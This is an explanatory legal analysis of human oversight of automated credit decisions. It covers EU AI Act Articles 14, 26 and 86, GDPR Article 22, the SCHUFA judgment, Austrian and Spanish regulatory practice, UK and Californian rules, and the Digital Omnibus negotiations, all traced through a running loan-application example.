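1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. The employee should know that the model saw few self-employed people in training, and should be able to see that rejections jumped from 30% to 45% last week.
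2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. The paragraph singles out systems that give people recommendations, which is what the lender's model does.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.62 could be a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants, and these may justify different decisions.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The employee can lend to someone the model would reject.
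5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a credit model, that presumably means applications wait in a queue. A system that rejected everybody while it was switched off would not be safe for the applicants.

All five are abilities, so the provider has not necessarily broken Article 14 if the employee has every one of them and still signs 7,000 recommendations without reading any.

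Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, gait or other features with a database. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this category includes a system that searches station cameras for a fugitive's gait, but not a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport.

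A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 100 visitors with a list of banned fans, and each checker catches 80% of the mistakes. If the two work independently, the first misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those, so the stadium turns away 4 innocent people. If the second checker just agrees with the first, the stadium turns away all 20. Separate verification therefore matters, although one of the two people may be the system's operator, according to recital 73 in the text from the European Parliament and Council.

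The two-person check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to someone being detained. The check also does not apply to decisions about loan applicants.

### What the deployer owes its staff and the applicant

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. Still, an employee who can confirm a rejection with one click but needs two signatures to overturn it clearly has too little authority. Support arguably includes time, so a lender that allows four minutes per file might have to show that four minutes is enough.

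The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, which contain the oversight measures from Article 14. Otherwise it may organise its own staff as it likes. If the instructions require an employee to read every rejected application, the lender has to arrange that, but if they only recommend "appropriate human review", the lender can choose. Oversight in practice therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions, and a provider with cheaper competitors has little reason to make them demanding.

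The deployer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. After the deployer decides, Article 86 gives applicants the right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the model's part in it. They have this right only if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

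An explanation is useful if it reveals a mistake, such as the model counting a one-off tax bill as a monthly expense. But Article 86 doesn't give the loan applicant a right to a new decision, so the lender could explain the error clearly and leave the rejection in place.

### The Act does not say where the overseer stands

Article 14 does not specify at which step of a process oversight must happen. The lender could have an employee read each recommendation before any letter goes out. It could let the software send the letters while a manager watches the figures and steps in when something looks wrong. Or it could review a sample of cases the following week and reverse the mistakes. All three are defensible under paragraph 4, so the text does not settle whether oversight should be human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop.

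The Act's wording is ambiguous about when overseers should intervene. The power to override the system "in any particular situation" suggests that they should be able to intervene in individual cases. But the power to "reverse" an output implies that it already exists and may have had consequences. Recital 73 mentions mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which leaves the timing to them.

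The choice matters to applicants. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 400 people who would have repaid. An employee who reads every file could correct any of these mistakes before the rejection letter goes out. A reviewer who reopens a random 5% of rejections will see about 20 of the 400, and the other 380 or so will have to appeal.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires two people to check a biometric match before anyone acts on it, so the legislators could have specified when oversight must happen for other systems too. Leaving the timing open elsewhere is reasonably defensible, because Article 14 also covers systems that mark exams, prioritise emergency calls and control machinery, and a human check before every output would make some of those useless. Still, the legislators could have set a rule for credit, where an extra day rarely does much damage. They left that to providers, deployers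 and the committees that write standards.

### Which systems the duties cover

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them.

The Commission also says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a credit model is still for assessing credit when somebody signs its output. (Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, human involvement can determine whether the article applies.) The Commission's view is sensible. If a signature could take a system out of the high-risk class, lenders would pay people to sign, and the rules meant to make those people effective would no longer apply.

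What can take a system out is a minor role in the process. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission interprets narrowly:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Software may sort school applications by year group, turn scans into text or find duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks files or labels documents "useful" and "less useful".
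- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report. It may not change anyone's rights or economic position.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A benefits office could use it to find officials' inconsistent rulings, provided that a person then reviews those cases properly.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim. A system that recommends what to do about a particular claim does too much.

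For preparatory tasks, the Commission considers the system's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". The law therefore addresses the system's position in the process in much more detail than the person's.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. The profiling doesn't have to concern the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. The software could otherwise qualify for the exemption, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

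Providers can't avoid the Act's requirements by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision. It would treat linked AI agents the same way.

The exemption's main weakness is that providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But an authority first has to suspect a misclassification, and providers save money if they conclude that they qualify.

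These guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already issued a practical guide to Article 14.

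### The loan application under the draft guidelines

Applying the draft to the five steps gives an uneven result:

| Step | Is there a high-risk AI system? | Which deployer must assign overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A credit agency computes scores | Yes | The agency |
| 2. Software rejects 3,000 people below a cut-off | Perhaps not | Possibly none |
| 3. A model recommends yes or no for 7,000 people | Yes | The lender |
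| 4. An employee signs each decision | The signature does not change the answer for step 3 | The lender, for the model |
| 5. Rejected applicants appeal | Not if software only handles complaints | None |

The model in step 3 is clearly high-risk. Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, and because the model does this by profiling them, it can't be exempted. The employee in step 4 is the obvious choice for overseer, though the lender could appoint someone else.

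The agency's scoring system in step 1 is high-risk too. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which an agency passes its scores to another company that decides on the loan. The agency must therefore assign overseers, but they can only correct scores and never see the loan applications.

The protection may fail at step 2. An instruction to reject everyone who scores below 550 involves no inference, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system under the Act. If the cut-off is part of the same product as the model in step 3, the authorities would probably treat the two as one high-risk system. If the lender's own staff wrote the rule separately, the lender may have no duty under Article 14 or 26 to have anyone oversee those 3,000 rejections.

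Article 86 has a similar gap. Its right to an explanation applies only against a deployer that makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The agency deploys the scoring system but doesn't decide on the loan. The lender decides, but arguably uses only the system's score, not the system itself. The applicants, who have the least human contact in the process, also have the weakest claim to oversight under the AI Act. A court could close this gap by reading "deployer" broadly, and data protection law may cover the applicants anyway.

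In step 5, complaint-management software is not high-risk as long as it doesn't reassess anyone's creditworthiness. Article 14 would therefore not apply, even if the software put appeals in the wrong queue for three months.

The limits of the credit category leave out some other systems that affect borrowers:

- **Fraud detection.** A system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is exempt, even if the lender then uses its output to assess credit. A false fraud alert could therefore sink an application without any duty of oversight for the system that raised it.
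- **Pricing.** A system that only sets interest rates is outside the category, although a product that assesses credit and sets the rate together is inside. Personalised marketing is outside as well. The lender that uses a model to find customers who will accept a high rate would probably have no duties under Article 14.
- **Holiday loans.** The Commission does not consider leisure and travel loans essential services. A system for those alone is not high-risk, but one that also handles mortgages is.

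A lender could also become a provider under Article 25 if it set up a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk to assess loan applicants, because this would change the chatbot's intended purpose. The lender would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 as well as the staffing requirements of Article 26.

### The new timetable

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for credit scoring and most other listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for the listed uses. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, lists it as in force.

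Whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies listed uses as high-risk has also been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

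Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft, written before the amending law was final, gives that date as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender has no such deadline, so it could keep using an old credit model for years without complying, though there will be arguments about whether retraining it counts as a design change.

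In recital 2 of the amending law, the European Union justifies the delay by citing missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which it says made compliance more of a burden than expected. The Commission's own guidelines on classification were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026 and came out in May. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Without standards or guidelines, a small provider has to guess what "effectively overseen" means and may be fined if it guesses wrong.

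The case against the delay is that affected people must wait longer for the Act's protection. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a year, it will decide on about 13,000 during the extra sixteen months with no duty under the Act to have a competent person oversee the model. The legislators wrote that they wanted to simplify matters "without reducing the level of protection", which is hard to reconcile with postponing that protection for so long. Delay also rewards the companies that prepared least. Civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

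The lack of standards is a better reason to delay the obligations of providers than those of deployers. Designing a screen that helps people notice errors is hard, and a good standard would save much wasted effort. But a lender doesn't need a European standard to let its employees overrule a credit model or to give them time to read the file. The legislators postponed both sets of obligations, though they could have kept the original date for deployers under Article 26, at least for systems whose providers had already supplied proper instructions.

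They also softened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI and now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains, but until it applies, a lender can satisfy Article 4 by doing rather little.

### What the draft standards add

Standards are supposed to turn "effective" oversight into something that a provider can build and an inspector can check. Two international documents are relevant, but a company that follows either one is not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

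ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, addresses whether people can control automated AI systems. It covers how an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes between the machine and a person, what time and other resources that transfer takes, and how to test it. This is most useful for machines that move, such as a car whose driver has two seconds to take over. It is less useful for a loan officer reviewing a file, whose difficulty is mostly in judging the case correctly.

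ISO/IEC 42105 is closer to Article 14 in subject. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, dates the project's start to August 2023 and the draft standard to November 2025. As the title suggests, the standard offers guidance.

The most important draft for the AI Act is the European prEN 18229-3. It contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its model is not the main audience. The draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment there until 7 October.

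Anyone can buy the draft, at prices from €105.20, but only the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The committee's ongoing work is confidential, as ETUC notes in its newsletter. The contents show how the drafters have organised the subject:

- **Risk and time.** The provider identifies what could go wrong and how quickly a person would have to react. There are separate clauses for overloaded overseers and for cases in which nobody could intervene in real time.
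- **Types of oversight.** The draft divides measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.
- **Measures left to the deployer.** The provider has to specify and document these, and one clause concerns limits on the risk that remains.
- **The overseer's understanding.** There are clauses on training material, on help with interpreting outputs, and on testing for automation bias as well as making people aware of it.
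- **Intervention.** Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own requirements, as does bringing the system to a safe state.
- **Remote biometric identification.** The software must prevent the use of identifications that nobody has reviewed, and there are mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

The testing clause could improve on Article 14, which mentions only awareness of automation bias. A provider might have to show people wrong recommendations and count how many they accept. But the draft covers automation bias in less than a page, which leaves little room to specify how many participants such a test needs or what error rate counts as failing.

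The division of oversight into three types comes closest to specifying where the overseer belongs in the process, because each type involves the person at a different time. Retrospective review would matter most to the lender. If the final standard accepts it for credit decisions, a lender could reject applicants automatically, review some of the cases later and still count as providing oversight under the standard. The effectiveness of that oversight would depend largely on how soon the review happens, how many cases it covers and whether the reviewer can still grant the loan.

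The draft has several stages left before it has any legal effect. ETUC reported in late 2025 that the Commission would check every requested standard before its public enquiry, which should reduce the risk of a late rejection. But by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published, according to the European Parliament's research service. The human oversight standard would need to be published within about a year for providers to have it before their duties begin.

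## Which step of a multi-step process counts as the decision?

The 3,000 applicants the lender's software rejects in step 2 may have no claim to oversight under the AI Act, partly because a simple cut-off may not be an AI system. They have a better claim under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions. It covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple the software. But the restriction applies to "a decision", and it isn't obvious which step of a five-step process that is.

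### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The text appears in the judgment that accompanies Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

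The European Data Protection Board, which advises on how to interpret the GDPR, reads the rule as a ban that applies by default, as Mireille Hildebrandt explains in the legal journal Jotwell. The Court of Justice agrees, although the wording sounds like a right to opt out. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant invokes it, so the rule also protects people who have never heard of it.

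The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court has held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or religion. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

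These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. In the loan example, the credit agency and the lender are both controllers.

Under the GDPR, if an employee really considers a file before deciding, the decision is not solely automated, and the lender doesn't need any of the exceptions. This gives the lender a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and then argue that the decision happens there. Under the AI Act, a human signature doesn't change whether the credit model is high-risk.

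### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) say that lawyers had paid little attention to how Article 22 applies to multi-stage processes. They describe five complications, all of which can arise in the loan application.

A process can include plenty of human input and still decide some people's cases without any. An employee signs 70% of the lender's decisions, but nobody looks at the other 30%, which are all rejections. Article 22 refers to effects on "him or her", which suggests that a regulator should look at each applicant separately rather than at the process as a whole. On that reading, the lender has made 3,000 solely automated decisions.

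It is also unclear which step counts as the decision. The credit agency would say the lender decides. For the 7,000, the lender would point to the employee's signature. It might point to the meeting where its managers set the cut-off at 550 for the 3,000. The managers did decide something at that meeting, but they knew nothing about the individual applicants. If choosing a rule counted as human involvement in every later case, hardly any decision would be solely automated, since somebody chooses the rules for almost all software.

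It is also unclear whether a possible effect is enough to make a decision significant. The agency scores all 10,000 applicants. A bad score ends an application, while a good one only lets it continue. If only the actual effect counts, the same calculation is a significant decision for the 3,000 people with bad scores but perhaps not for the other 7,000. Nobody can tell who is in which group until the software has run, but the agency needs to know beforehand whether it must have an exception. If a possible effect is enough, Article 22 protects all 10,000, including people the score helped.

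Early automation can also rule out an outcome before anyone gets involved. Suppose an applicant asks for €12,000 and the software sets a maximum of €4,000. An employee then reads the whole file, phones the applicant and carefully decides to lend €4,000. The employee made that decision but had no power to lend the other €8,000, which was probably what the applicant most wanted to discuss. In a similar example from Jotwell, software estimates how much someone is willing to pay, and staff may use the estimate when they decide about insurance, housing or credit. Because staff make the final decision, the estimate can fall outside Article 22.

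A law about decisions also draws attention to the final step. An inspector might spend a week checking whether the employee in step 4 reads the files, and never examine the agency's records, which still show a debt the applicant repaid in 2021 as unpaid.

Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. Hildebrandt saw a related risk that AI laws covering only systems that learn from data would miss simple rule-based software that has the same effect on people.

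### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA puts each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

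The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract.

The Court of Justice went through the conditions in Article 22 in turn:

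1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation.
2. It must be solely automated. This was easy, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about scores that a machine produces, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's work was profiling.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

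On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that a score which plays a "determining role" in granting credit is itself a decision.

The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave OQ with a right to information that nobody had to supply. If the score were only preparation and the bank alone made a decision, she could not demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

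Before the judgment, according to Noguera, companies generally believed that a final human decision kept them outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, a bank employee's decision does not necessarily keep the agency outside it. The agency has made its own automated decision before the employee sees the file, so it needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to determine whether German law provided one. They had serious doubts, since the German statute regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

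In the loan example, the agency's score is now very likely the decision for the 3,000 applicants below the cut-off. The cut-off is also an automated decision, so these applicants may have claims against both the agency and the lender. Those claims largely fill the gap left by the AI Act's right to an explanation, which may not apply to the cut-off.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The Court added that people must get a clear explanation of how their data led to the result. It also said that companies claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the competing interests.

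One reasonable objection to the SCHUFA ruling is that an agency sells the same score to many lenders, who may use it differently. If one lender rejects everyone below 550 and another gives the score little weight, the agency's calculation is a decision in relation to the first lender but perhaps not the second. Yet the agency did the same thing for both and may not know how either uses the score. Human intervention at the agency is also of limited help, because its staff can't grant a loan.

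Still, the agency is the right place to correct some mistakes. If it has confused two people with the same name, correcting its records helps the applicant with every lender that buys the score, whereas an employee at one lender can at best ignore the score for one loan.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court used "draws strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases" without setting a threshold. It didn't need one in SCHUFA's case, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score usually determined the outcome, but other cases will be less clear.

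The refusal rate among people with low scores is a natural place to start, but it means little on its own. Consider three lenders, with invented figures:

| Lender | Refusals per 1,000 low scorers | Refusals per 1,000 high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 970 | 200 |
| B | 700 | 650 |
| C | 700 | 200 |

Lender A's use of the score is close to the facts in SCHUFA. Lender B refuses most people whatever their score, so the score probably has little influence. Lender C is the difficult case. A low score makes refusal far more likely there, so the lender seems to draw strongly on it. But 300 low scorers still get a loan, which is too many to say that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

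Even with a 97% refusal rate, staff may be copying the score, or they may be checking each file properly and reaching the same answer because the score is accurate. To tell the difference, a regulator would have to find out what staff look at and what they do when a score is plainly wrong. A numerical threshold would also be easy to evade. A lender could approve a random 5% of low scorers and then argue that the score no longer determines the outcome.

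It is also uncertain whether the ruling applies within a single company. If the employee in step 4 almost always follows the lender's own model, the model's recommendation is arguably the decision itself. But the Court was worried about a gap that arises when three parties are involved, and here the lender has both the information and the power to lend. The question may not matter much in practice, because under the EU guidelines described below, the employee's signature doesn't count as human involvement if the employee only copies the model's recommendation.

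Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment as well. A company that scores job applicants for employers would be in much the same position as SCHUFA if employers rarely interviewed the low scorers.

### A contract refused within about a minute

An Austrian decision shows what the SCHUFA ruling can mean in practice. A consumer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. After the privacy organisation noyb initiated complaints, the Austrian Data Protection Authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection.

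In September 2025 the authority held that KSV1870 and the supplier had each made an automated decision in that minute. KSV1870 made one by producing the score the supplier relied on, and the supplier made the other by screening the application.

The authority accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for entering into a contract, so the supplier could use that exception. KSV1870 could not use any exception, because it had no contract with the consumer, no explicit consent and no law that authorised its decision. The English text of the GDPR refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be read to include the supplier, but the German text has "the controller", which fits the authority's view better.

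The authority prohibited KSV1870 from processing the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without consent. It reprimanded the supplier for failing to explain its automated process properly and found that KSV1870 had also breached its transparency duties.

The supplier may screen this customer automatically, but KSV1870 may not provide the score the supplier used to do it. The supplier could ask the customer for consent or find other evidence. It could also have an employee weigh the score against other facts. The score might then no longer be decisive, and KSV1870 might not need an exception. The ruling could therefore encourage the supplier to involve a person, even though the authority didn't require it to.

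The prohibition protects only one person, but the practice is common. datenschutz-notizen reports that noyb coordinated data requests by 2,440 people about another agency, CRIF, and found that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, or more than 11 per person. Authorities have also enforced the duty to explain. On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving standard phrases instead of an intelligible explanation to people whose credit card applications its software had rejected.

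### What counts as meaningful human involvement?

If the employee's signature in step 4 is a human decision, Article 22 doesn't apply to the lender's treatment of the 7,000. If the signature is a formality, the lender has made 7,000 more automated decisions. EU guidelines from 2018 say that a company can't avoid the ban by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

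Spain's data protection authority has turned this into a more detailed test. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends checking four things:

- **Authority.** The person must be able to change the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision can't change it, or the software's prediction of reoffending that contributed to it.
- **Preparation.** The person must understand both the subject and the system. For an automated diagnosis, that means a health professional in the right specialty.
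- **Independence and diligence.** The organisation must not penalise people for disagreeing with the software or limit how often they may do so. Staff may also defer to the software out of habit, so the organisation should keep reviewing how they decide.
- **Means.** The person needs information, suitable tools, enough time and a chance to step in before the decision takes effect.

To show why reviewers need time, the authority gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. If one of the lender's employees works through the 7,000 files over 220 eight-hour days, each file gets about 15 minutes. If the lender wants them all done in one 40-hour week, each gets about 20 seconds, but the signatures in its records would look the same.

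The requirement to step in before the decision takes effect affects where the person belongs in the process. AEPD gives the example of boarding a flight, where the effect may come too soon for anyone to intervene. A later review can still help a rejected applicant, and Article 22 requires one on request where the lender relies on a contract or consent, but the original decision still counts as automated. Article 14 of the AI Act is more flexible, since overseers may sometimes exercise oversight by reversing an output afterwards.

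The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The statute doesn't require a minimum amount of time or training. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. That could make the law clearer, but it could also let ministers approve very light checks.

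Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK. Significant automated decisions are generally legal there if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The main restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data (Article 22B). A British lender could therefore reject the 3,000 automatically without relying on a contract, consent or a special law. It would also have less reason to pay someone to sign decisions without reading them, because it would avoid only the safeguards by doing so.

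California's definition is more concrete than the UK's. Its privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

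An employee who knows what a score of 0.62 means, reads the bank statements and can overrule the model would meet the Californian definition. The definition doesn't mention time, although someone with only 20 seconds could hardly analyse the other information. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. This was close to the idea in SCHUFA that a score can be decisive even if a person makes the final decision, but the agency removed that provision.

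| | Spain (AEPD) | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person need? | Authority, preparation, independence, information, tools and time | Not specified, but involvement must be meaningful | Authority, and knowledge of how to use the output |
| What must the person do? | Assess the case before the decision takes effect | Take part in the decision in a meaningful way | Review the output and other relevant information |
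| What if involvement is inadequate? | The ban applies unless there is an exception | The decision is usually legal, with safeguards | People get notice and usually a way to opt out or appeal to a person |

California's rules would help borrowers less than this suggests. They count lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, and that exemption probably applies to much of what a consumer lender collects.

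The Spanish test is the most useful of the three for the employee in step 4 because it covers working conditions as well as formal powers. But an inspector applying it has to judge diligence and independence, which are hard to see from outside. All three tests concern a person who is already part of the process, so an inspector can use them to show that nobody was meaningfully involved in the 3,000 rejections, but not to determine whether the lender should have involved someone.

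### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital laws. Lawmakers have adopted the part that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. They are still negotiating the part on data protection.

The Commission wanted to change the article in two ways. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which has three exceptions, with a rule allowing such decisions only in those three situations. It would also change the exception for contracts so that an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it instead.

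EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new structure turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into "a permission with conditions". In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, similarly sees a move away from a general ban.

"Forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" logically permit the same decisions. But judges usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and in SCHUFA the Court relied on the wording about a "right" when it described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A lender's lawyers would have somewhat stronger arguments if that wording were removed.

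The change to the contract exception could matter more. At present, an applicant can argue that it was not necessary for software to reject the 3,000, because the lender employs people who could have read the files. That argument would fail under the proposal. EDRi warns that the change would significantly expand companies' discretion.

There is also a good argument for the change. Given enough time, a person could make almost any decision about a loan, so under a very strict test the exception would almost never apply. Online customers often want an answer in minutes, and a lender that had to pay someone to read every application might charge more or stop offering small loans. The Austrian authority had already let the energy supplier use the exception, so the proposal would partly confirm how at least one regulator applies the law. The Commission said it proposed the change to provide greater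 legal certainty.

However, the Commission's draft recital gives the word "necessary" little effect. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive one, but the alternatives never include having a person decide.

Governments in the Council of the EU have repeatedly changed their position on this. The Council's first compromise text, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22.

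A narrower change returned two months later. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), the April draft kept the prohibition and the right but moved the point about human alternatives into recital 38. The June draft, in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also contains the recital. Under it, a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a person could make it.

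The Council's drafters gave the critics the structure they wanted and companies much of the flexibility the Commission had proposed. A recital has less legal force than an article, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary".

The governments were supposed to agree on a position in June. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech technology association AAVIT, reports that they postponed this after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. They agreed on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February 2027.

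That date may slip. Members of Parliament have proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 of them on data protection and online privacy. In December, *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that disagreements within the largest political group, the centre-right EPP, had paused Parliament's negotiations. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

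If the final law follows the June recital, the lender would have a stronger case for rejecting the 3,000 applicants automatically under the contract exception. The applicants could still ask for a person to review their applications. If one in twenty did, the lender would need staff to review 150 files instead of 3,000, and nobody would review the other 2,850.

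## Where in the process can a person change the outcome?

Whether a person can correct a mistake in processing a loan application depends on what they see, when they see it, and what happens if they do nothing. A lender can therefore put a person at every step and still leave nobody able to correct a particular mistake.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms are a poor guide to where a person can change the outcome, partly because they come from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three of them. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's actions can become training data for the model.

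The European Commission defined three forms of human oversight in a footnote to its 2019 paper on human-centric AI. "In the loop" means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle. "On the loop" means that people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. "In command" means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

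These definitions overlap. The Commission put overriding a single decision under "in command", along with the much bigger choice of whether to use the system at all, though overriding seems closer to the work of someone who monitors the system. It put design work under "on the loop", even though the designers may have left long before the system handles its first loan application.

Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, defines "in the loop" more clearly, as requiring a person's affirmative action before any decision goes ahead. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* gives a less clear example of "on the loop", in which a navigation system offers a driver several routes to pick from and lets the driver adjust the settings on the way. But picking a route is an affirmative action, so the driver seems to be in the loop for that part of the trip.

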